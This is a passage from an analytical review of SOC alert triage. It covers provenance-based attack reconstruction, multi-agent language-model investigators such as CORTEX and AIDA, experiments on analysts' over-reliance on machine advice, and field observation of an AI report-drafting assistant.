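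An arrow means only that one thing could have influenced another. A browser that has been open all day may have received data from a hundred websites before it saves a file. The log does not record which site the file came from, so the software links the file to all of them. On the day of the staged attack, the average alert had a graph of about 2,000 points, many of them irrelevant. The graph also lacks some real causes. The malware slowed a computer, which led to a phone call and then the technician's visit, but neither the slowdown nor the call left a record that would connect the malware to the visit.

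### Following the rarest path

NoDoze, the system that Hassan and colleagues built, uses rarity to decide which arrows matter. It lists every path that runs through the alert, up to a set length, and works out how usual each step is:

(times this source did this to this destination) / (times this source did this to any destination).

It counts each event at most once per computer per day. If an archiving program has sent data over the network 1,000 times, but only once to a particular address, that step gets a value of 0.001.

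NoDoze multiplies this figure by a weight for the source and a weight for the destination. Executable files and addresses on a list of known malicious ones have low weights. It then multiplies the results for all the steps in a path to get the path's regularity. The anomaly score is 1 minus the regularity. Longer paths would score higher just for having more steps, so NoDoze corrects for length.

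Suppose the script in the 02:47 incident starts two programs, a logging tool and an archiver, and the archiver sends its output to two places. All the weights are 1, and we can ignore the length correction because the paths are equally long. The first step in each path, the remote session starting the script, has a value of 0.2.

| Rest of the path | Second step | Third step | Regularity | Anomaly score |
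|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script starts logging tool, which writes to the system log | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Script starts archiver, which writes to the backup disk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Script starts archiver, which sends data to an unfamiliar address | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

To build the story, NoDoze starts with the most anomalous path and keeps adding the next one until the gap between their scores exceeds a set maximum. With a maximum of 0.01, it would keep only the last path, so the analyst would see a remote session, a script, an archiver and an unfamiliar address. That would be what she needs if this is a theft, but if it is the holiday backup, the software would have removed the best clue, the copy on the backup disk, because writing to that disk is normal.

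NoDoze counts events within one company, whereas Defender's ranking formula measures rarity across many customers. NoDoze should therefore score a company's own routines as ordinary if the history is long enough. Hassan and colleagues used ten days of history, and a job that runs once a month has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in that time. A step that is missing from the history has a value of zero, and a single zero reduces the regularity of the whole path to zero, which gives the path the maximum anomaly score of 1.

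### How well NoDoze performed

Hassan and colleagues ran NoDoze on 191 computers at NEC Labs America for five days, during which they simulated 50 attacks. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 314 were false. With the threshold set to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones, leaving about 50. About half of the alerts left for an analyst would then be real, up from one in seven.

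That is the best possible result on those alerts, because the researchers chose the threshold already knowing the correct answers. Two assumptions also favour the system. The researchers assume that every real attack includes at least one unusual event, which excludes intruders who use only ordinary administrative actions. They also assume that nobody has altered the logs, but attackers can sometimes influence what the logs contain, and a story built from those logs will repeat anything false in them.

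The researchers knew every step of ten of the attacks, so they could check the stories against them. The full graphs had between 848 and 8,323 points, and NoDoze cut them to between 8 and 23. The shortened graphs contained every step of the attack in eight cases but lost some in the other two, because a path was longer than the limit or scored too low to be included.

These systems can be slow. NoDoze took up to 200 seconds each for 95% of the alerts, including the time to build the full graph. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) note in *Carbon Filter* that provenance methods can take over a minute per alert. At one minute each, the 13,764 daily alerts at Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre would need about 229 hours of processing, or ten machines running around the clock. That is feasible, but less so for a SOC with many times as many alerts.

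### What newer software adds

*Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) later extended provenance analysis to alerts from tools that match events on individual computers against known attack behaviour. Current correlation products also join alerts from different sources, such as sign-in records, cloud storage and individual machines. The only link between two of these alerts may be a shared account and a similar time. That is weaker evidence than a record of one program starting another, but the analyst's screen can show both links as the same kind of line.

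In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues counted 30 studies of correlation and attack reconstruction. The representative studies relied overwhelmingly on public test data or simulations, so there is little evidence of how well the methods work in a real SOC. The survey recommends comparing any such system with a simple method of grouping alerts, because a complicated graph may be no better than grouping them by machine and hour.

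Language-model agents also run their own searches and write the results in prose. A provenance graph might have an arrow from the archiver to an address. A model can turn this into "the attacker exfiltrated company files", adding an attacker, a purpose and a judgement about who should have the files, none of which were in the log record. Two recent designs try to control this by dividing the work among several agents.

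### CORTEX: a division of labour

In CORTEX, the triage system by Wei and colleagues, one agent manages the process and another decides which of seven kinds of check an alert needs. Specialist agents run those checks, and a final agent combines the findings into a report with a verdict, supporting evidence and suggested follow-up questions. If the verdict is to take no action, the report must also give a reason: suspicious but expected behaviour, a faulty rule, faulty data or insufficient evidence.

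Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working SOCs and compared it with a single agent that had the same tools. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of real cases caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX scored 0.78 and the single agent 0.66. On the other alerts, CORTEX scored 0.86 and the single agent 0.77. CORTEX took 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, and used nearly six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work among agents and how much came from the extra computation. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security company.

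The paper gives no figure for missed cases, which matter most in triage. It reports a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, but describes this as computed on the alerts that the system judged not to need action. Read literally, that would mean 14.2% of the alerts it proposed to dismiss were real. A false-positive rate of 14.2% usually means that the system wrongly escalated 14.2% of the harmless alerts.

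The F1 scores imply about 177 correct escalations and 307 correct dismissals for every 100 wrong verdicts. About 51 of those 100 mistakes were misses under the literal reading, and about 49 under the usual one. Either way, CORTEX missed an estimated 22% of real cases, or around 50 for every 177 it caught, even though it escalates an alert if any one check calls for it. "Real" here means that the SOCs had escalated the case, so some of the misses may be alerts on which SOC staff were too cautious.

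### An investigator, a reviewer and a judge

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA, their own design, with five common designs. AIDA's three main parts are an investigator, a reviewer and a judge. The reviewer receives the retrieved records and the investigator's verdict, but not the investigator's private reasoning. If the judge finds the evidence incomplete, it can order another round of searches instead of deciding.

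The paper describes an alert about a harmless email login. The investigator found seven successful logins to one account within three minutes and concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that a script was using a stolen account. The reviewer objected that there had been no failed logins and none from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. Nobody had found such a program, but the judge closed the alert because it considered the search complete and the search had found no evidence of an attack.

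The judge overturned the investigator on 31 of the 1,247 test alerts, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the investigator had wanted to escalate. The argument after the investigation caught no attack that the investigator had dismissed, so AIDA's low miss rate, 3.1%, came from the investigator. The judge never ordered a second round.

A smaller test points the same way. Tsegai and colleagues took out one role at a time on 300 alerts, of which 54 were attack alerts. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

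| Design | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and reviewer | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Most of these differences are too small to rule out chance. The exception is that when the judge was removed and the reviewer made the final decision, false alarms rose from one to nine. The reviewer's contribution is unproven, and adding the reviewer to the other two more than doubled the number of tokens.

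The investigator's instructions may partly explain why it did so much better than the five simpler designs. They direct it to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try other searches when one comes back empty. They also state that for scanning and other reconnaissance, the alert itself is often the only evidence. The team adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, in which nearly all the attack alerts came from someone probing a website. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from website probing. Five alerts are far too few to judge the design, but one of the missed alerts involved someone gaining administrator rights, which is closer to the 02:47 incident than website probing is.

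AIDA also did well in a second scenario with different attacks, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other one because the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing except the original alert. The reviewer and the judge agreed with the investigator, but they had seen the same incomplete evidence, so their agreement added little.

The agents' instructions include a warning that a false-positive verdict closes the alert, which "may receive no further human review". In the main test, AIDA closed about 1,017 of the 1,247 alerts, including seven attack alerts. If a SOC used it as the instructions describe, no analyst would reach or even confirm the verdict on 82% of its alerts. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions. But closing an alert may itself be a high-impact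 decision, and nobody can tell in advance which closures will be.

### How a story goes wrong

Software can merge unrelated events. In another of Hassan and colleagues' staged attacks, an ordinary user opened new command windows, which read a file that the attacker had changed. The full graph therefore linked the user's harmless work to the attack. NoDoze dropped these links because they were common, but in a different case it kept some irrelevant network connections because they were rare. An analyst who trusted that story could waste time on harmless websites or blame a colleague.

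The story can also lack a link because the connecting event is not in the logs, falls beyond the length limit or would only appear in a search that nobody ran. Two halves of one attack then look like two minor incidents, and each may rank too low for anyone to open.

The third kind of error is a wrong starting cause. Software tends to begin a story with the earliest event it has connected. Suppose the 02:47 story begins with the sign-in, but malware on the administrator's laptop had stolen his password the week before. Every sentence in the story might be true, yet the obvious response, changing the password, would leave the malware in place to steal the new one.

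Finally, a story can leave out an innocent explanation. Software that selects for rarity does this almost by design, as with the backup disk. In other cases, the software lacks the data that would supply the explanation. AIDA had no access to change records or approved maintenance plans, and Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events remain ambiguous without such information. They suggest adding a tool that lets AIDA search it.

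The last kind is the hardest to notice, because nothing in the story needs to be false. Imagine that the logs for the 02:47 incident contain five events:

| Event | As an intrusion | As routine maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 02:47: The administrator's account signs in from a new country | A thief uses a stolen password | The administrator signs in from his hotel |
| 02:58: The account starts a script on the file server | The thief runs a tool for collecting data | He starts the monthly backup he forgot |
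| 03:02: The script stops the database | Open files would be locked and impossible to copy | Files must not change during the backup |
| 03:10: It packs 40 gigabytes into an archive | The thief prepares the data for removal | The backup compresses the data |
| 03:31: The server sends the archive to a new address | The thief takes the data | The backup company has moved to a new data centre |

Both accounts explain every event, and a provenance graph would have the same points and arrows for each. Checking each arrow would confirm it but would not show which account is true. For that, the analyst needs evidence that fits only one account, such as last month's script or the name of the address's owner.

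A long chain can also create false confidence. Suppose the odds that such an incident is an intrusion are 1 to 100, and each event on its own is three times as likely in an intrusion as in maintenance. If the analyst treats the five events as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and gets a 71% probability of an intrusion. But a thief's script and a backup script would both carry out the last three steps automatically, so those steps add no evidence once she has counted the script. The odds rise only ninefold, and the probability is 8%.

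### Jurors and stories

Jurors face a similar problem when they have to make sense of evidence that witnesses present in pieces. The psychologists Pennington and Hastie (1987) argued in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that people facing complex decisions often summarise the evidence as a causal model. In their "story model", a juror builds a story from the evidence, learns from the judge which verdicts are available, and picks the verdict that best matches the story.

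Jurors add a good deal to the evidence when they turn it into a story. In one study, people who had come for jury duty but had not sat on a trial watched a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial and explained how they had reached their verdicts. According to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, 45% of the events they mentioned had never come up in the trial. *Juries and Stories* (OnFiction, 2011) describes another experiment, in which participants took an unexpected memory test after giving their verdict. Those who had voted guilty were more likely to recognise statements that belonged to the guilty story.

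Evidence also persuaded mock jurors more when it followed the order of events than when it was scrambled. In one experiment, researchers varied how easy it was to construct a story. Verdicts changed even though people remembered the evidence equally well, so better memory does not fully explain the effect of order.

A machine-written incident is always presented in story order. If analysts respond as the mock jurors did, this format will make an account more convincing whether or not it is true. Analysts are worse placed than jurors in one respect, because a triage screen usually lacks the rival story that the defence offers at a trial. But unlike jurors, analysts can search the logs for more evidence. They also have technical training, which the mock jurors' task didn't call for, and motive matters far more in a murder trial than in most alerts. The experiments give good reason to expect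 an effect in a SOC, but they don't show how large it would be.

The 45% figure is also a reason not to idealise analysts who work without software. They will build their own stories of an attack, and may fill the gaps with events that never happened. A fair test would compare the software's errors with theirs.

Another result suggests a way to weaken the story's influence. When participants judged the case once, at the end, they reasoned as the story model predicts. When they gave a judgement after each block of evidence, they started from an initial opinion and adjusted it bit by bit. A SOC could have analysts record a provisional view of the first few records before they see the full account. This might introduce a different bias, since a first impression can be hard to shift, but that impression would come from the analyst rather than the software.

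### Summaries for people who were not there

The last step of an investigation is to summarise the incident for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested whether a language model could write good summaries by itself and whether it could help analysts write theirs. Their experiments involved 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents.

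Writing the summary is easier than telling a story at triage because people have already gathered the evidence and largely settled what happened. The model only has to report their conclusion. A model that did this well could still invent a thief at 04:20, when the evidence is two log records. The analyst who investigated the incident is also well placed to correct the summary, while a tier-1 analyst may know nothing about an alert except what the software has written.

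Mistakes in a final summary can still do harm. An auditor or lawyer who reads it was not present for the incident and may have no other account of it. The SOC can also use the summary as evidence later, as Elastic does with the recorded reasons for past closures.

### Stories that a reader can check

The best reply to these worries is that analysts can correct an explicit story more easily than a bare score. For example, an analyst can open the record behind "the script sent data to an unfamiliar address" and find that the address belongs to the backup company. NoDoze's graphs have 8 to 23 points, which is few enough to check, while 8,000 would be too many to read.

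Tsegai and colleagues' results lend this some support, at least for software. In two of the simpler designs, an agent reviewed its own work and could see its earlier reasoning. One corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In AIDA, the judge sees the claim and the records but not the reasoning, and it corrected 31 wrong verdicts without making any right ones wrong. The designs differ in other ways too, so hiding the reasoning may not fully explain the difference. If people are similar, an analyst might do better with a short claim and its sources than with a fluent argument. Tsegai and colleagues left how analysts would use AIDA's records to future work.

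Links to evidence help an analyst find steps in the story that are false or have no evidence behind them. They help less with omissions, because an event that the software left out has no link to click. To spot omissions, the analyst needs to know where the software looked. AIDA logs whether each search found records, ran but found nothing, or failed to run. A search that found nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened, and a search that failed to run is no evidence, yet a prose summary could report both as "no further suspicious activity".

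Even this log covers only the searches that the software could attempt. A SOC could add a short list of the checks that no tool had made, such as "change calendar not checked, administrator not contacted" for the 02:47 incident. This list would help the analyst judge whether there was a thief more than another paragraph describing him would.

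## Controlled experiments: analysts with and without machine advice

Only experiments with people can show whether analysts would use a list of missing checks or accept the software's story. A test of automation bias needs advice that is sometimes wrong, because otherwise someone who copies the advice does as well as someone who works out the answer. It also needs a comparison group that judges the same cases without advice, so that researchers can tell whether mistakes came from the software or from the difficulty of the case.

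### Excess error

Excess error is the error rate of people who receive wrong advice minus the error rate of unaided people on the same cases. For example, one group of analysts might judge recorded intrusions without advice and wrongly close 20% of them, while a second group sees the same intrusions with a recommendation to close and wrongly closes 45%. The excess error is then 25 percentage points. Without the first group, an experimenter might attribute the entire 45% error rate to the software.

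Using the same cases matters because software tends to fail on hard ones. If unaided analysts would have closed 40% of the intrusions that the software got wrong, the excess error is only 5 points.

A third group, correctly told to escalate, would show how much good advice helps:

| Advice on a real intrusion | Wrongly closed | Difference from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| Wrong ("close") | 45% | 25 points worse |
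| Right ("escalate") | 8% | 12 points better |

If the software is wrong about one intrusion in ten, analysts who use it will close 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 8% = 11.7% of intrusions, compared with 20% without it. In this example, the software would have to be wrong about nearly a third of intrusions before analysts did better without it. A trial that reported only the average would correctly show that the software makes analysts more accurate. But accuracy and independence of judgement are separate results, because the analysts' error rate still changes by 37 points depending on which recommendation they see.

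Small experiments can easily miss an effect of this size or find one by chance. If each person handled one case, the 25-point figure would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way with 50 people in each group, and about 35 points with 13.

### A trial with security staff

The trial closest to everyday SOC work is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which tested an investigation tool from Dropzone AI. In July and August 2025 the Alliance, a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people to use either Dropzone or two conventional tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) says the participants worked in SOC and incident response roles.

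Everyone investigated the same two alerts. One concerned access to a cloud storage area, and the other a series of failed logins that might have come from someone trying stolen passwords. The Alliance counted participants as accurate if they correctly decided whether the alert needed further action. It also checked their written answers for seven expected steps, which gave a completeness score. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives these results:

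| | With Dropzone | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on the storage alert | 97% | 68% |
| Accurate on the login alert | 85% | 63% |
| Fall in completeness from first alert to second | 16% | 29% |

The group with Dropzone was also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

Published accounts of the accuracy gain differ. Virtualization Review puts the accuracy of the group without Dropzone at 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains from 29 and 22 points to 11 and 4. The Cloud Security Alliance's (2025) press release lists gains of 22% for the first scenario and 29% for the second, the reverse of the order in its own figures.

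Dropzone had an interest in the result because the trial tested its product. Dropzone AI (2025) announced the study as released "in partnership with" the Alliance but also called it independent. According to the Alliance's press release, the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, and Dropzone is a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence over the content. This is better than a vendor evaluating its own product, but it is generous to call the study "independent".

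The trial had no group that received deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot measure excess error. If Dropzone reached the right conclusion on both alerts, participants who copied it would have scored as well as those who investigated carefully. The completeness scores have a similar weakness, because participants could mention a step from the machine's report without having thought about it.

Virtualization Review reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and takes this as a sign that the gains did not come from over-reliance. That inference is weak because, by the Alliance's figures, the unaided group was about as confident as the aided group but made many more mistakes, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict may also feel as sure as one who has worked out the right one.

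The Alliance attributes the steeper fall in completeness to fatigue. But two alerts are unlikely to tire an analyst much, and the second may have been harder to document.

The experiment could feasibly have included a wrong-advice condition, because the alerts were simulated and a false recommendation would have left no real system exposed. It had about 74 people per group, and roughly 50 to 60 are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-percentage-point increase in the error rate. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, it would have needed about 290 per group.

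Microsoft reported that in its earlier randomised trials of the Security Copilot assistant, both novices and security professionals worked faster and more accurately with it. Those trials compared work with and without the assistant, so they too measured its benefit and not the effect of wrong advice. The language models behind such products have changed so much since 2023 and 2024 that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

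### Help from a chatbot

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, came closer to testing wrong advice by recording what people did when a language model made mistakes. They asked 34 people from varied backgrounds to sort phishing emails from legitimate ones. They also asked 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity, none of them professional analysts, to decide whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion.

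Participants judged some examples alone and others with an assistant they could question. The assistant used Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic, both now old models.

| | Person alone | Person with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| "Phishing" verdicts that were right | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| Intrusions caught | 59% | 75% | 50% |
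| "Intrusion" verdicts that were right | 73% | 78% | 100% |

People with the assistant caught more intrusions than either people or the assistant alone, which suggests that they did more than copy it. But the sample was small. Each of the 24 people judged one intrusion with help, and 18 of them (75%) caught it, compared with the 14 expected at the unaided rate. Everyone also did the unaided part of this task first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

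The researchers counted the times when participants and the model disagreed and how participants resolved it:

| | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to the model's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Changed a right answer to the model's wrong one | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |

Switching to the model's answer helped far more often than it hurt, but judging how people handled wrong advice also requires knowing how often the model was wrong. In the traffic task, 13% of its responses were incorrect, or about six if it gave one response in each of the 48 sessions. Participants gave up a right answer in five cases, so they may have been misled almost every time the advice was wrong. Six sessions are too few to settle the matter, but they justify a larger test.

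In the email task, participants' odds of following the advice were nearly five times as high when the model gave a definite answer as when it gave a hedged one. Tariq and colleagues did not assign the phrasing at random, and the model may have given more definite answers on the easier emails. They note that participants followed confident answers even when these were wrong, and sometimes ignored cautious ones that were right.

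This study cannot give the excess error either, because participants judged different examples with and without the assistant.

### An assistant that gives no verdict

In *ContextBuddy*, a related CSIRO project, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that recommends evidence instead of a conclusion. It selects which data about an alert are worth examining and shows how those data count for and against each possible type of attack. The team trained it on the choices of simulated analysts, then tested it with 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before.

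Each person classified four alerts under each of three conditions. With all the data on screen, they got 65% right. With only ContextBuddy's selection, they got 87% right and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. When they could add data to the selection, accuracy fell back to 65%. However, this condition always came last, so fatigue may explain the drop.

The improvement from 65% to 87% amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52. The first condition also may not have been unaided, because participants rated their use of explanations there at 4.1 out of 5, about the same as in the other conditions. The experiment therefore probably compared two amounts of machine help.

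Each set of four alerts included a harmless event that the AI had misclassified as an attack. Nobody classified this event correctly with all the data on screen, but seven of the 13 participants did with ContextBuddy's selection. This may show that people can overcome a machine's mistake, but some participants could also have got it right by following ContextBuddy, which classified one of the three such events correctly when working alone. If that event was one of the two that the researchers alternated between the first two conditions, about half of the participants would have seen it with ContextBuddy's selection.

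### When most alarms are false

An alert is a kind of advice, since it flags activity as suspicious. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Layman and Roden tested whether people judge alerts differently when more of them are false. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through security courses, computing mailing lists and the university's IT security office, and analysed the results of 51. Participants played junior analysts, though probably few of them worked as analysts.

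The alerts reported "impossible travel", in which one user signs in from two places too far apart for the time between the sign-ins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. One harmless explanation was a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. A playbook helped participants tell false alerts from real ones. Each participant judged 50 alerts without knowing how many were false.

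| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were right (average) | 75% | 76% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% comes from the second group having fewer real alarms, rather than from poorer judgement. Based on the first group's figures, a typical participant escalated about 21 of the 25 real alarms and five of the 25 false ones. Someone who judged at the same rates in the second group would escalate about six of the seven real alarms and nine of the 43 false ones, so only about 39% of their escalations would be real. The two groups also made the right decision about equally often.

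Participants with more false alarms took about 21 seconds per alert, compared with 16 for those with fewer. They may have checked more carefully, or false alarms may have taken longer to judge.

The researchers found no significant difference in the share of real alarms that participants escalated. But the experiment could easily have missed a difference, because the second group saw only seven real alarms, and the averages (78% and 69%) differ more than the medians. Even the 86% false alarm rate is well below the rate in many SOCs. Layman and Roden mention an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails when only 1% were malicious.

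Both groups received wrong advice in the form of many false alarms. But no group judged the same sign-ins without an alarm, so the experiment does not show how much the alarm itself led people to think something was wrong.

### Do early mistakes put people off?

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants triage a stream of simulated alerts with an AI tool that gave a recommendation, a short explanation and cues about its confidence. The researchers deliberately included misleading recommendations, recorded decisions and response times, and asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked.

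Some participants accepted the recommendations faster and with less scrutiny as the session went on. Others, who saw a misleading recommendation early, kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. Participants, including some who had been sceptical of the tool, were also more likely to accept a recommendation worded assertively than one that was hedged.

The paper is hard to weigh because it gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. Some participants were not professional analysts, and no group worked unaided. Malamas and Koutras state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way for everyone. This seems to contradict their results, which compare people who met an early misleading recommendation with people who did not. The research grew out of their work on two EU-funded projects.

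A much larger experiment outside security directly tested the effect of early mistakes and found essentially none. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and chosen which ones would be wrong. They randomly gave each participant either three correct figures or three wrong ones at the start. The two groups performed much the same over the next seven figures.

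Random assignment makes Beck and colleagues' result more reliable than the pattern in the SOC simulation. But three examples may be too few to change someone's opinion of AI, and an analyst who has seen a tool fail during a real incident may remember it for years. The idea that early failures permanently set analysts' attitudes is still plausible, but it needs a better test.

### People who check a machine's work

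Beck and colleagues' experiment also shows which mistakes people notice. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. An analyst may similarly find it easier to spot a wrong address in a machine-written story than to see that the theft it describes is actually a backup.

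Nobody extracted the figures without a suggestion, and people working without one might have broken the same rules, so the missed 69% does not measure how much error the suggestions added.

Participants with a favourable attitude towards AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did and were less accurate overall. The researchers did not randomly assign these attitudes, but the difference persisted after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The German Research Foundation partly funded the work.

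These participants were ordinary online workers, whereas *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested professionals on a task from their own job. In the experiment, 1,339 practising teachers in Greece reviewed a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

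When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

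Teachers ended up well short of the fair mark under both labels, even though the checklist made it nearly obvious. This supports the earlier objection that a junior colleague's draft can also mislead a senior colleague. Labelling the source as an AI increased the error in one direction, but the increase was much smaller than the error present under either label. No teacher marked the work without a suggested mark, so it is unknown how much of that error the suggestion caused.

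The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to expect that technical people will be naturally good at checking machines.

### Would the results transfer to a SOC?

These two experiments resemble a common SOC arrangement, in which software supplies an answer and a person decides whether to change it. They make it more plausible that analysts leave some of the software's mistakes uncorrected. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also supports this, since it found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

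Two differences suggest that these experiments could understate over-reliance in a SOC. First, the advice was wrong more often. Beck and colleagues gave people wrong figures in four of the seven cases they scored, and Goulas and colleagues gave every teacher a wrong mark. An analyst whose tool is wrong once in a hundred alerts has much more reason to stop checking. Second, participants had the answer in front of them, whereas an analyst may have to find a change ticket in another system.

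Other differences suggest the opposite. Mistakes had little or no consequences for the participants, while an analyst who dismisses an intrusion may have to explain the mistake to her employer. Analysts can also search for more evidence or phone someone, and they may know from experience which of the tool's verdicts to doubt.

The direction of the error may not transfer simply from teachers to analysts either. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took a harsh mark as a sign of competence. If analysts reacted similarly to an AI's "malicious" verdict, they would escalate more harmless alerts. A tool that wrongly recommends closing an alert is more dangerous, and a test with teachers can't show how analysts would respond to it.

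### Tested remedies

In their experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not improve accuracy. A larger reward might work, since the bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it. But participants may already have been trying their best, in which case telling them to try harder would not help.

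Participants corrected the AI less often when doing so took more effort. Beck and colleagues asked half of the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical model. Making it easier to disagree would therefore lead people to reject more of the AI's output, both wrong and correct. A SOC might still want this for recommendations to close an alert, where mistakes do more harm.

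Designers could also change how the software presents its advice. Tariq and colleagues' results suggest that hedged wording leads people to follow advice less often, even when it is good. Wording that reflects how likely the advice is to be correct would be more useful. ContextBuddy's approach of showing evidence without a verdict is promising, but Singh and colleagues did not compare it with a version that gave a verdict, so their experiment does not show that this approach reduces over-reliance.

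Another remedy is to have people judge the case before they see the advice. According to earlier research summarised by Singh and colleagues, delaying the advice can reduce over-reliance but may lead people, particularly experienced analysts, to rely on it too little. None of the security experiments compared delayed advice with immediate advice. Answering first evidently does not always prevent over-reliance, because some of Tariq and colleagues' participants started with the right answer and still switched to the model's wrong one.

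The trade-off can make the remedy counterproductive. Return to the invented analysts, who wrongly close 45% of intrusions after wrong advice and 8% after right advice. Suppose that judging first changes these figures to 30% and 14%:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrongly closed, advice shown at once | Wrongly closed, analyst judges first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| 29% | 18.7% | 18.6% |
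| 50% | 26.5% | 22.0% |

Judging first makes analysts more independent in every row, but more accurate only if the software is wrong more than about 29% of the time. A SOC whose software is wrong less often could have analysts judge first only on the random samples it uses to check calibration, and would lose little accuracy overall.

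## Observation at work: what analysts keep and change in machine-written reports

In an experiment, researchers choose the cases and usually know the right answers. In field observation, they give up both advantages to see how analysts handle real tickets that the analysts have to sign. They can also see what analysts conclude, whereas logs of the default queue order record only what analysts open.

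*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares reports drafted by an AI agent with the reports that analysts filed on the same tickets. It is the closest look so far at what analysts accept from a machine and what they change.

### An assistant built inside a SOC

Two doctoral students worked as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC during about 14 months of fieldwork. They trained on its tools, took regular shifts and kept field notes. Analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one browser tab to another, and only a small fraction of the time deciding what the results meant. For example, an analyst might check an outside address with a reputation service, search the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it, find out which device held that address at the time, and look up the device's owner.

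The researchers therefore built a language-model agent, the Companion, to do the lookups and draft the report. The analyst enters a ticket number and gets a verdict, the evidence for it and a recommended action. The agent can only read data, so it cannot block an address or close a ticket. The analyst can follow each step on screen, ask questions and rewrite the agent's instructions. The models ran on a computer inside the SOC, which kept sensitive data on the university's network but limited the researchers to fairly small models.

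An earlier paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describes a test of a first version of the agent on eight tickets. The researchers worked each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They report that the agent reduced the time taken by about 40%, though the times they list give a reduction of 36%. First attempts are the fairer comparison, because second attempts benefit from familiarity with the ticket. First attempts averaged about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, but each average covers only four tickets, and the people doing the work had built the tool.

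Other analysts used the Companion during the last four months of the fieldwork. The main analysis covers 108 tickets up to 31 July 2026, excluding the researchers' own. Six analysts contributed, and three of them account for 100 of the tickets.

### Text, verdict and recommendation

Banstola and colleagues checked separately whether the draft's content, its verdict and its recommended action reached the filed report.

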